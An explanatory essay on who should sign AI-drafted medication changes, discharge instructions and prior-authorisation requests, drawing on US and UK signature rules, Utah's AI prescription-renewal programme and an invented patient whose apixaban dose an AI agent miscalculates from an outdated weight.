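# Who should sign off AI-assisted medication changes, discharge instructions and prior-authorisation requests

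## Three clinical actions and what a signature on each one does

Much of the work in hospitals and clinics ends in a signed document. A doctor signs an order to change a patient's dose, a nurse signs a record that she went through the discharge instructions with the patient, and a clinic puts a clinician's name on a form that asks an insurer to pay for a drug. AI systems now draft many such documents, often inside the electronic record that staff already use, and vendors expect the systems to finish some of the work alone. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person authorises a drafted action to take effect. Hospitals have to decide who that person should be, and the answer may differ by document.

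### The three actions

A medication change means starting, stopping, substituting or re-dosing a medicine. A renewal, which continues an existing prescription unchanged, generally requires less of the person who signs it. The order usually comes from a prescriber, a professional licensed to order medicines, who enters it in the record or has a colleague do so. A pharmacist checks the order and supplies the drug, which a nurse gives or the patient takes at home. Mistakes affect the patient's body directly. They also last, because a patient who goes home with the wrong dose on the bottle will probably take that dose until the next appointment or until something goes wrong.

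Discharge instructions tell patients which medicines to take after leaving hospital, what to eat or avoid, and which symptoms mean they should return to the emergency department. They tend to have several authors. The discharging clinician supplies the plan and the medicine list, the bedside nurse adds practical advice and explains the instructions to the patient, and template text fills the gaps. The patient is the person least able to notice a mistake in them.

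The discharge summary is written for the next clinician rather than the patient, so research on summaries is weak evidence about leaflets. According to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, Stony Brook University researchers compared AI and human summaries of 60 long hospital stays, and physician reviewers preferred the AI version for 95% of them. Both kinds contained errors, and the researchers wanted a physician to confirm every draft before use. A family doctor who sees an odd dose in a summary may call to check it, but most patients can't tell that a dose is odd.

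Prior authorisation is the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. Office staff or a nurse usually fill in the request from the chart, giving the diagnosis, the drug and the reasons for it, and often a list of cheaper drugs the patient has already tried. The request is part medical argument and part paperwork, and AI drafts handle the medical argument better. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models averaged above 97% on a scoring scheme across 45 physician-validated scenarios, with no invented clinical facts detected. However, six categories of administrative content had to come from other data sources.

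People in the industry tend to regard prior authorisation as the safe place to start, which is only partly right. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build, install or use health care AI in the United States. One of them said that start-ups choose prior authorisation and billing because errors there do little harm. A request doesn't directly change what a patient takes, but a poor one can leave the patient without treatment while the clinic argues with the insurer, and one containing false information may be approved. A false treatment history can also be copied back into the chart, where a later clinician may rule out a drug because it appears to have been tried, though the patient never took it.

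### Preparing, deciding, authorising, transmitting

Each of these documents passes through four steps. Someone prepares it in a form that could take effect, someone decides that it is right for this patient, someone with the power to do so authorises it, and someone sends it to the pharmacy, the patient or the insurer.

When orders were written on paper, the steps were easy to tell apart because different people often did them. A doctor decided what to prescribe at the bedside, a clerk wrote out the order, the doctor signed it and the clerk sent it to the pharmacy. American rules still reflect that arrangement. Noridian, a company that processes claims for Medicare (the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65), says in its *Signature Requirement Questions and Answers* that staff with the legal authority to do so may write down a physician's spoken order. The person who writes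 it down is a preparer and cannot authorise it.

Electronic records long ago combined authorising and transmitting in a single click. AI drafting also changes when the decision is made. When a person prepared the document, the decision came first because somebody had to tell the clerk what to write, but AI can produce a draft before the clinician has decided anything. The clinician then has to decide in the moments before the click, and may not do so at all. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes a broad shift in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer".

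The decision owner is the clinician who made the underlying clinical decision and is responsible for that part of the patient's care. A reviewer checks and signs a draft, whether or not they made the decision behind it. An order written out by a clerk always had a decision owner, but one proposed by an AI system may have none until someone becomes the owner by signing it. That person may believe they are only checking someone else's work.

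### What the signature adds

A signature's most basic function is to make an order valid. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which contains the conditions that hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients, requires a practitioner responsible for the patient to promptly date, time and authenticate every order, including verbal orders. The person who provided or evaluated a service must authenticate other entries in the record about it. So a nurse can sign for teaching a patient about a new drug without having the power to sign the order for the drug. A screen with one "sign" button for both acts does little to distinguish them.

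A signature also records that a particular person judged the matter, but it is less clear how much judgment it records. According to *Signature Requirements*, a guide from ACHC, which accredits health care providers, the signer's mark indicates their "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Those words set very different standards, since a person can take on an obligation without reading the page or knowing what it says.

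According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, CMS, stated in July 2025 that a physician or other qualified practitioner must sign any medical record transcribed by another party, including AI and dictation software. This requirement suits a system that transcribes what a doctor said better than one that proposes a new dose, because in the second case there is no spoken decision for the doctor to compare the text with.

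Finally, a signature names somebody to answer for the contents. This matters most for an attestation, a signed statement that the facts given to an insurer or authority are true. When a practitioner uses an alternative to a handwritten signature, Humana, a large American insurer, holds both the person named and the provider responsible for the authenticity of the attested information. Signatures can also affect payment. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) warns that the agency may deny claims if the entries supporting them do not meet its signature rules, and its *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) extended the clarified policies to prior-authorisation review.

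### The people who might sign

A professional's scope of practice is what their licence and the local rules allow them to do. Physicians have the widest scope. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate clinical training, diagnose and prescribe. Some American states let them do this on their own authority, while others require an arrangement with a physician. Physician assistants also diagnose and prescribe, usually with some formal tie to a physician or a practice.

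Pharmacists check and dispense medicines, and can query an order or decline to fill it. Many can also adjust specified medicines under a written agreement with a prescriber, called a collaborative practice agreement. In the United Kingdom, pharmacists and nurses with a further qualification can prescribe independently.

Registered nurses assess patients, give medicines and teach people how to manage at home. They generally can't prescribe under their licence, but they may follow instructions that a prescriber approved in advance. Medical assistants, who are unlicensed in most American states, measure weight and blood pressure and enter information for a clinician to approve. Office staff handle forms, telephone calls and insurers. They have no clinical scope of practice, but a clinic can authorise them to submit documents on its behalf.

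The table gives the usual pattern in the United States. Hospitals and clinics vary, especially in the last two rows.

| Action | Usual preparer, without AI | Usual signer | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication change | The prescriber, or a colleague entering the order | The prescriber, or a pharmacist acting under an agreement | Pharmacist, nurse, patient |
| Discharge instructions | Discharging clinician and bedside nurse, with a template | Discharging clinician for the plan and medicines; registered nurse for the teaching | Patient and family |
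| Prior-authorisation request | Office staff, medical assistant or nurse | The prescriber, or authorised staff submitting in the prescriber's name | Insurer |

### Systems that advise, draft or act

How much rests on a signature depends on how far the software has gone by the time a person sees its work. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort medical language models, the text-generating programs behind most of these tools, into four levels:

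- **L0:** the system explains things in general terms, for instance what an MRI scan is.
- **L1:** it extracts and rearranges information, such as the medicine list in a discharge note.
- **L2:** it makes a recommendation about a particular patient but takes no action.
- **L3:** it plans a task, operates other software and leaves the result in a queue for a clinician to review. Their example is an agent that gathers earlier test results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off.

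For sign-off, the step from L2 to L3 matters most. The feature Best Care Choices for My Patient is advisory. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes how it shows the clinician which treatments similar patients received and how they fared, and the clinician then decides what to do. To follow such advice, the clinician still has to turn it into an order. Ye and colleagues count this as a drawback because it adds work and invites copying errors. But writing the order also makes the clinician settle on the drug and the dose, a benefit they do not dwell on. At L3 the order is already written, and the clinician can agree with a click.

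Advice can cause harm even when a human has to act on it. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out that software inside the patient record can influence clinical decisions without placing any orders.

Ye and colleagues also describe systems beyond L3, which they call closed-loop. These would carry out low-risk steps under a policy approved beforehand, without approval for each action. The person signing would therefore approve the policy, perhaps months before the patient arrives. Such systems were some way from ordinary practice when Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conducted their interviews between August and December 2025. Nearly every participant reported that current systems needed continuing human oversight, and one put the autonomy of the systems in use at "0%".

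### One agent, three documents

Vendors have since moved quickly to automate drafting. In February 2026 Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a feature that listens to a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) reports that in March Houston Methodist became the first organisation to use it for bedside nursing. The same suite also handles prior-authorisation requests and discharge summaries, the documents written for the next clinician. According to figures Epic presented at a trade conference, reported in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, clinicians completed discharge summaries 20 to 30% faster, and Summit Health, a medical group, cut the time to submit a medication prior authorisation by 42%.

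Epic also reports that Summit Health accepts 92% of the AI-generated prior-authorisation responses without edits. At Providence, a 51-hospital system, the comparable tool had a 91.8% acceptance rate in the first week after an upgrade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence's AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*. An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether the drafts are good or busy people have stopped reading them closely, a tendency known as automation bias.

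The separate tools are also merging. *What Epic is signaling for 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes plans for software that prepares orders with live suggestions drawn from laboratory results, guidelines and prior-authorisation requirements. In *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (TechTarget, 2026), an Epic vice president imagined a visit about high blood pressure in which the assistant would show which medication changes the patient's insurance covers and run the authorisation checks on the spot. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic enabled its agents to perform tasks in other companies' applications.

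The person using the AI also varies. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* reports that Oracle Health, a rival supplier, opened its AI agent to hospital nurses nearly two years after launching it for physicians. The nursing version, however, handles charting and summaries.

We can infer from these products and plans that a single agent could read a chart once, then queue the order, the leaflet and the insurance form for approval on one screen. The evidence is weakest for the leaflet, because Epic's figures concern summaries for clinicians rather than instructions for patients, although both documents draw on the same chart and medicine list. Whoever opens the screen may be qualified to approve only one of the three items. An office worker who knows the insurer's form thoroughly should not approve a dose, and the prescriber who can judge the dose may never have seen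 the form.

Without AI agents, clinical paperwork is slow partly because documents keep changing hands. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which sends forms back and forth among nurses, doctors and administrators. Most of that is delay that patients would be glad to lose. But each hand-off also puts the document in front of someone who knows something the previous person did not, and an agent that completes the whole job in one pass removes those readers as well as the delay.

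### An invented patient

Mrs Doyle, an invented patient, is 81 and about to leave hospital. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. She takes 5 mg of apixaban, a drug that reduces clotting, twice a day to lower her risk of a stroke.

That is the usual dose for her condition. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's official American label, recommends reducing it to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria based on age, weight and creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work poorly. The hospital's AI agent applied the rule correctly but used a weight of 58 kg from an old entry in the chart. Mrs Doyle now weighs 66 kg.

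| Criterion for the lower dose | With the old weight | With her current weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 81, met | 81, met |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 58 kg, met | 66 kg, not met |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.3, not met | 1.3, not met |
| Recommended dose | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |

The agent has queued three documents:

- An order that cuts her apixaban to 2.5 mg twice a day.
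- Discharge instructions that tell her to take the reduced dose.
- A request asking her insurer to pay for another drug, with a statement that she "tried" a cheaper one. In fact her doctor discussed the cheaper drug with her, and she never took it.

The order looks routine. Apixaban comes in a 2.5 mg tablet, and the label halves the 5 mg dose for patients taking certain interacting medicines, so prescribers and pharmacists see the smaller dose regularly. The likely harm is a stroke that the full dose might have prevented. The label's boxed warning about clots covers stopping the drug early, which is more drastic than halving the dose, but too little of the drug exposes her to the same kind of danger. Too much exposes her to bleeding, which can be fatal, so a reviewer cannot avoid harm by always choosing the higher or the lower dose.

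Checking the documents against each other would not help, because the leaflet matches the order. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose will also get 2.5 mg if the screen shows the old weight. The nurse who weighed Mrs Doyle that morning has the right figure but may have no reason to connect it with her apixaban. Mrs Doyle and the doctor who discussed the cheaper drug with her both know that she never took it, but the member of staff who submits the insurance form may have only the draft to rely on.

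## The view that the clinician who made the decision must sign

The traditional answer is that the clinician who decided on a treatment should sign every order that continues or changes it. On this view, the doctor who manages Mrs Doyle's apixaban should sign her dose cut, however accurate the AI agent's arithmetic. That doctor knows why she takes the drug and can examine her. They may also see how she does on the new dose, and a pharmacist or nurse with a question knows whom to ring. A reviewer who doesn't know Mrs Doyle has only her chart, which is wrong.

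Some people who defend this view want the treating clinician to sign, while others would accept any licensed clinician who reviews the case properly. The difference matters once the treating clinician goes off shift, because only the second group would let a colleague sign.

### The objection from doctors in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed a start-up called Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions with an AI chatbot. At first a doctor would approve each renewal, but if results were good, only a sample would be checked later. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians and physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, including three physician assistants.

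The board mainly argued that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It warned that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told AP in a personal capacity that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed. He also noted that Doctronic's list of renewable drugs included blood thinners, the class that includes apixaban, and that these become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

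The American Medical Association has similarly warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in a statement quoted in SAN's *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that a renewal may involve checking symptoms since the last visit, laboratory results, other illnesses, interactions, side effects, whether the patient takes the drug as prescribed, and whether the goals of treatment have changed. Setting a new dose is unlikely to require less review than a renewal.

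The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes routine renewals as "administrative work". But when the state answered the board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the AI system must itself screen for side effects, interactions and allergies and evaluate whether the drug still works. So both sides accepted that a renewal calls for a fresh assessment, but they disagreed about whether software could make it. The state refused to suspend the programme because a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to the pharmacy.

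That is a reasonable answer to the letter, but it does not address the stricter version of the view. The board wanted "properly licensed medical practitioners" to oversee renewals and never asked that the original prescriber sign them. Doctronic's reviewing doctors are licensed but have not been treating the patient. *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that the patient's own doctor receives no alert about a renewal. The company sends the information to a shared medication database and leaves patients to tell their doctors. The person who knows why the patient takes the drug may therefore be unaware that someone else has renewed it.

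Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told AP that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have income at stake, but anybody with access to medical records could check Smith's claim that patients change within six months.

### What Mrs Doyle's doctor would notice

Mrs Doyle's doctor would probably first ask why the dose should change now. Doctors usually cut the dose of apixaban after an event such as a bleed, worsening kidney function or the start of a drug that interacts with it. The doctor who has looked after her all week knows that none of these has happened. A doctor who hasn't treated her can't be so sure, because the chart may be incomplete, and may assume that a colleague chose 2.5 mg as a precaution.

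Once the doctor asks the question, the mistake is easy to find. Mrs Doyle's age alone doesn't justify the lower dose, so the order must rest on her weight. Nobody can reliably tell 58 kg from 66 kg by eye, but the doctor can ask the nurse who weighed her that morning. The doctor would also know if Mrs Doyle came in with heart failure and some of the 66 kg is fluid. In that case, her weight will drop with treatment, and someone should look at the dose again after she goes home. A reviewer could not learn this from the corrected weight in the chart.

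The argument that the clinician who made the decision will see the result is weaker here, because a hospital doctor may never see Mrs Doyle again and too little apixaban causes no symptoms unless a clot forms. The argument works better for a blood pressure tablet, whose effect shows up at the next reading. Sending the order to the treating doctor is still very useful, because that doctor could catch the error. But even the best-informed doctor may approve the draft between two other tasks without asking why the dose should change.

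### Signing on a colleague's recommendation

The General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* (2021) sets standards for UK doctors, including those who sign a prescription that somebody else has proposed. It allows doctors to prescribe only when they have "adequate knowledge of the patient's health". A doctor who prescribes on a colleague's recommendation must be satisfied that the patient needs the medicine, that it suits this patient, that the prescription is within the doctor's own competence, and that there is enough information to proceed safely. Doctors can delegate the assessment to someone with the right training and enough information about the patient, but they remain responsible for the steps they take to make sure that the prescription is appropriate, necessary and safe.

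Similarly, competent staff may prepare repeat prescriptions, but the General Medical Council expects the doctor who signs them to make sure each one is safe and appropriate. At each review, the doctor should check that the patient takes the medicine as directed and still needs and tolerates it. The council thinks this may be particularly important after a hospital stay.

So the council allows someone other than the person who first chose the treatment to sign, as long as the signer knows enough to have made the choice. A doctor who accepts a colleague's recommendation on those terms becomes a decision owner and can't claim afterwards to have been only a reviewer.

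The General Medical Council also gives duties to the person who recommends a drug to a colleague. They must consider whether the colleague has the information and experience to prescribe it safely, and should be willing to answer questions. Physician associates, the British counterparts of physician assistants, work under this arrangement because they cannot prescribe. An AI system has no professional registration and cannot have duties to a colleague. No second professional is answerable for its proposal, so the doctor who signs it ought to check it more carefully than a colleague's recommendation.

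### Who may prepare a prescription and who may sign it

American law comes closest to the strict version of the view in its rules on controlled drugs, such as opioids. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's regulation *Manner of issuance of prescriptions* (2011), a secretary or agent may prepare a prescription for a practitioner to sign, but the practitioner is responsible if it doesn't meet the legal requirements. CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations, showed the same wording in February 2026.

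In one set of training slides, the DEA states more bluntly that a practitioner cannot delegate the signing of a prescription. In another, it tells pharmacists that they have no authority to prepare any part of one for the practitioner. A secretary can prepare a prescription but a pharmacist can't, because the pharmacist has a separate responsibility to check it and would be checking their own work.

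Electronic signing also requires proof of identity. The eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) requires two of the following three: something only the practitioner knows, such as a password, a biometric, such as a fingerprint, or a separate physical device. Practitioners must not share these credentials or let anyone else use them to sign. According to the DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A*, only individuals whose identity has been confirmed may receive the credentials. An AI agent could presumably fill in the prescription, as a secretary does, but these rules appear to leave it no way to sign.

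The same regulations require the screen to show the practitioner the patient's name, the drug, its strength and quantity, the directions, any refills and the prescriber's details. If anyone alters these after the practitioner has marked the prescription as ready, the practitioner must review it again. One authentication can cover several prescriptions for the same patient only if the practitioner has marked each one as ready separately, with its details on display. A hospital could sensibly apply that last requirement to any screen where an AI agent queues several documents at once.

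But the rules do more to establish who signed and what they signed than to check whether the prescription is right. They don't require the display to show the reason for the drug or the patient's weight or kidney function. Apixaban is not a controlled drug, so the rules don't apply to Mrs Doyle's order. If they did, her doctor would see 2.5 mg twice a day beside the correct name and could still sign the mistaken order with a fingerprint.

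### How the Medicare rule loosens the requirement

The Code of Federal Regulations has a more flexible rule for orders inside hospitals. The clinician who gave an order can authenticate it, and so can a colleague who is also responsible for that patient's care. That colleague must comply with state law, including scope-of-practice limits, and with the hospital's policies and bylaws.

CMS introduced this alternative in 2006 for five years. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Comply with CMS' CoP for order authentication* gives a covering physician and a practice partner as examples of who might use it. After the alternative expired in January 2012, only the ordering practitioner could sign, but that May CMS made it permanent in the Federal Register (2012). ICD10monitor's *At Three in the Morning, Who Has Signing Privileges?* describes the kind of problem it solves, in which a hospital doctor gives an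 admission order at the end of a seven-day stretch and then leaves town.

The second signer still needs some connection with the patient. Horty Springer (2014), a law firm that advises hospitals, quotes wording that suggests the signer should know the patient's "medical plan of care, condition, and current status". A doctor whose only job is to clear a queue of drafts would struggle to meet that standard.

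In *Authentication*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, accepts policies that let a responsible colleague authenticate a verbal order when the doctor who gave it is unavailable, but it does not accept this for transcribed progress notes. The distinction makes sense because a colleague can take over responsibility for an order but cannot vouch for what another doctor saw at the bedside.

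The Medicare clause also helps less with AI drafts than it appears to, because it lets one clinician authenticate an order that another has given. No clinician has ordered the cut to Mrs Doyle's dose, so the doctor who signs the draft is the one giving the order.

### Whether federal law requires a human prescriber

Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that Utah's programme may conflict with federal law. They start with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the passage excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, they explain that dispensing a prescription drug without a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law" counts as "misbranding", which can bring civil or criminal penalties. A spoken order is enough if the pharmacist promptly writes it down.

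Gerke, a law professor, says in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper* that the prescriber must also authorise refills, and that on a plain reading of "practitioner" the prescriber is a licensed human. If she is right, a pharmacy that fills an AI system's renewal has no valid authorisation. Utah's waiver would not fix that, because federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The three also think that the software is probably a medical device, which would normally need FDA review before use. A doctor's signature would not necessarily solve that problem.

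The article says it is unclear whether the system complies, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also considers it unsettled whether the word "practitioner" can cover something that isn't human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal statute to let AI prescribe under certain conditions. Its sponsors would have little need for it if the statute plainly allowed this already, though legislators sometimes propose bills to settle a doubt.

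According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Utah and Doctronic reply that authority to prescribe is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument has some merit, because the federal phrase "licensed by law" depends on licences that states issue, and states have extended prescribing to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Perhaps a state could also extend it to software. AP reports that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

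But Utah did not issue Doctronic a licence to practise. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company. Agreeing not to punish unlicensed practice does not grant a licence, so the state's reply looks weak on this point. Officials did not address the federal question in their reply to the medical board. The FDA could settle much of that question in practice, but Gerke reports that it has taken no enforcement action.

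Even if Gerke and her colleagues are right that a licensed human must authorise the prescription, their reading doesn't favour the treating doctor over any other prescriber. It would stop an AI system from renewing drugs alone, but a telehealth doctor who has never met the patient could still authorise the renewal.

### When the decision owner is absent

The most serious practical objection is that the clinician who made the decision is often away, and paperwork that only they can sign has to wait. Hospital teams change with each shift, renewal requests go to whoever is covering, and many patients have no regular doctor.

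Doctors in a British general practice normally take turns to sign repeat prescriptions, according to Medical Protection's *Repeat prescribing for GPs*. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, sees a benefit in this because an early mistake tends to be repeated, and a new reader may spot what a colleague has missed. But *Prescribing pitfalls*, from MDDUS, another medical defence body, observes that GPs often check repeats less closely than one-off prescriptions, so the new reader may miss the mistake too. The benefit is also smaller when an AI system proposes a change, because the decision owner did not write the draft and is already a second reader.

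Delay can harm patients too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients run out of medicine and wait days for a renewal, and that the burden falls disproportionately on poor, rural and older people. Pavelle has a commercial interest, but N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, also welcomed anything that stops people dropping long-term medicines because they can't get an appointment. Downing did not consider AI renewal especially risky, but he worried that it might become the default for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors.

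The harm from waiting depends on the order. A patient whose apixaban renewal goes unsigned runs out and loses her protection against clots. If nobody signs Mrs Doyle's dose cut tonight, she stays on the dose a clinician chose for her, which is the right one. The prescriber's absence is therefore a better reason to let others sign renewals than to let them sign changes. But some changes are urgent. A patient whose kidneys fail at midnight may need a lower dose before her usual doctor returns.

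Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that arranging cover formally hands over responsibility. When a doctor goes off shift, the colleague who takes over their patients becomes responsible for their care and may sign. The Medicare clause fits this account. So do the controlled-drug rules in the eCFR, which require software to let only the prescriber named on a prescription sign it, so a covering doctor has to issue the prescription in their own name. When care is shared over the longer term, the General Medical Council requires everyone involved, including the patient, to agree. It also expects doctors who doubt their competence to ask for help or arrange for someone else to take over.

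A rota change can transfer responsibility for a patient without transferring knowledge of her. A doctor who took over forty patients at eight in the evening is formally responsible for Mrs Doyle's apixaban, but may know no more about her than a reviewer in another city. The handover has to include why she takes the drug, why she is on 5 mg and what would justify a change. If it doesn't, the covering doctor should either find out or leave a non-urgent draft unsigned until morning.

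When a patient has no regular doctor, nobody can hand over her care to the clinician who signs her renewal. That clinician has to learn enough about her to prescribe the drug as if for the first time, which will use up much of the time the AI draft was supposed to save.

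## The view that another licensed professional may sign within written limits

Supporters of a second view agree that someone with clinical training should authorise every medication change, but they don't think it has to be the doctor treating the patient. A pharmacist who adjusts anticoagulant doses all day probably knows the dosing rules for apixaban better than a surgeon whose patient takes it. They would have doctors write down in advance which changes the pharmacist may make and what information each must be based on. The pharmacist would sign those changes and refer the rest to the doctor.

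The argument for this view is that nobody knows every drug well, even though a medical licence lets a doctor order almost any of them. The treating doctor may know the patient best, but a pharmacist often knows more about how the kidneys clear a drug and what it interacts with. Some changes depend mainly on this knowledge, and requiring a doctor to sign them may cause delay with little benefit.

Written limits also let people work through difficult questions when they have time. A hospital committee can spend an afternoon debating when to reduce the dose of apixaban, while a doctor reviewing a draft may have only a few seconds.

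Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) divide the work of managing medicines in a similar way in *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*. They separate tasks such as collecting data, assessing the patient and checking safety because these differ in risk and the information they require. They look for where AI can help but leave every decision with a pharmacist, physician or other professional. A hospital could use the same division to choose a signer for each task, though the framework is conceptual and has no results from patients.

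### What pharmacists and doctors ask for

The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) has argued for pharmacist prescribing for years. In 2016 its chief executive, Paul Abramowitz, called for "interdependent prescribing", in which pharmacists prescribe as part of a team after their own organisation has vetted them, and said this "should be the norm" (Pharmacy Times, *AJHP's September 15 Issue Focuses on Pharmacist's Prescribing Activities*). When the American Medical Association campaigned against "scope creep", ASHP (2024) replied that pharmacists work within a scope that reflects their training, certification and peer review, and that every American state lets them take on larger clinical roles through collaborative practice with physicians.

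ASHP has since asked for more, and its delegates adopted a policy on independent prescribing authority in June 2024 (*From AI to residencies, ASHP passes 16 new policies*, Becker's Hospital Review). Later that year, its director of state policy, Kyle Robb, described a "standard of care" model to Pharmacy Times (2024), in which pharmacists may provide a service if they have the training and can match the care of any comparable practitioner, and the state removes detailed rules wherever it can. Iowa has gone furthest with this approach. Bedford (2026), in *More Than Messengers*, credits the Iowa model with expanding autonomous care and improving access where clinicians are scarce, but also notes payment problems.

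The Iowa model differs from the view in this section because it has no written list of permitted changes. It may work well for pharmacists who think of each change themselves. It is a weaker safeguard when an AI agent proposes the changes, because a signer with a long queue of drafts is tempted to approve some that go slightly beyond what they know, and no written limit prevents this.

ASHP (2024) wants pharmacists to take part in decisions about adopting and evaluating AI tools. *ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy* (Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, 2025) gives its fuller position. According to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacists Are Critical to Ensure Safe, Ethical Integration of AI*, the statement calls for pharmacists to validate AI tools, monitor them continuously and override them when necessary. Pharmacists can already block a bad draft when they check an order, but they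 can sign a draft only if the law or a prescriber gives them that power.

In the United Kingdom, a pharmacist with the prescribing qualification needs no agreement with a doctor. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society's *A Competency Framework for all Prescribers* (2021) sets the same standards for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and others, including that they recognise the limits of their own knowledge. These pharmacists therefore set many of the limits that an American pharmacist would find in an agreement. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates the profession in Great Britain, has redesigned training so that new pharmacists qualify as prescribers from 2026.

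Doctors' organisations are more willing to accept pharmacists who sign under an agreement than pharmacists who prescribe alone. The *Position Statement on Pharmacist Scope of Practice* (2021) from the American College of Physicians (ACP), which later objected to Utah's AI renewals, supports physician-led agreements that clearly assign pharmacists responsibilities matching their training. In *AMA warns against independent pharmacist prescribing*, O'Donoghue (2026) reports the Australian Medical Association's warning that autonomous pharmacist prescribing would "risk worsening patient outcomes", along with critics' accusation that the association is crying wolf.

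Independent prescribing by pharmacists is still unusual in American hospitals. In a 2024 survey described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message*, pharmacists prescribed independently for inpatients at 18.5% of hospitals, down from 26.7% in an earlier survey. Only 250 of 1,497 pharmacy directors replied, so part of the fall may be due to which hospitals answered.

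### Collaborative practice agreements

In a collaborative practice agreement, a prescriber and a pharmacist agree in writing on the patients and medicines it covers. The agreement might let the pharmacist raise the dose of a blood pressure drug in set steps up to a maximum. It would then list the blood tests the pharmacist must see first and the results that require referral back to the doctor. State law determines how much the agreement may include.

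The pharmacist then sees the patient, makes a change the agreement allows, signs it and records it where the prescriber can read it. The American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP) says pharmacists who work this way must have access to patients and their health information, assess patients, document what they do and take part in quality checks. A pharmacist who approves AI drafts in a central office without speaking to patients would meet only some of these conditions.

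The prescriber made the diagnosis and chose the general plan, but the pharmacist decides each change of dose and is the decision owner for that step. The prescriber remains responsible for whether the patient should be taking the drug at all, and for having agreed to sensible limits.

### Standing orders and protocols

A standing order is an instruction that a hospital approves before any particular patient needs it. It may allow a nurse to replace potassium when a patient's level falls below a set figure, without first calling a doctor. Under the Medicare rules for hospitals, staff may give drugs on such orders only if the orders meet the conditions in 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3).

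eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021) sets out those conditions:

- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must review and approve the order.
- The order must be consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups must review it regularly to see whether it is still useful and safe.
- A practitioner must authenticate it in the patient's record, under the same rule as any other order.

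*A-0457* (2013), CMS's guidance for hospital inspectors, requires the protocol to give specific criteria for starting treatment, such as a diagnosis or a test result. A nurse or another authorised person checks that the patient meets them, starts the treatment and adds the order to the record. A responsible practitioner authenticates the order afterwards, except for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines. That practitioner must be able to change, cancel or refuse to authenticate an order that the patient didn't need, though this can't undo a dose the patient has already taken.

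CMS also forbids hospitals from using standing orders in a way that requires staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. A nurse can confirm that a patient's potassium is below the figure in the protocol, but a hospital would break the rule, whatever it called the protocol, if it required the same nurse to decide whether an AI agent's new treatment plan was sensible.

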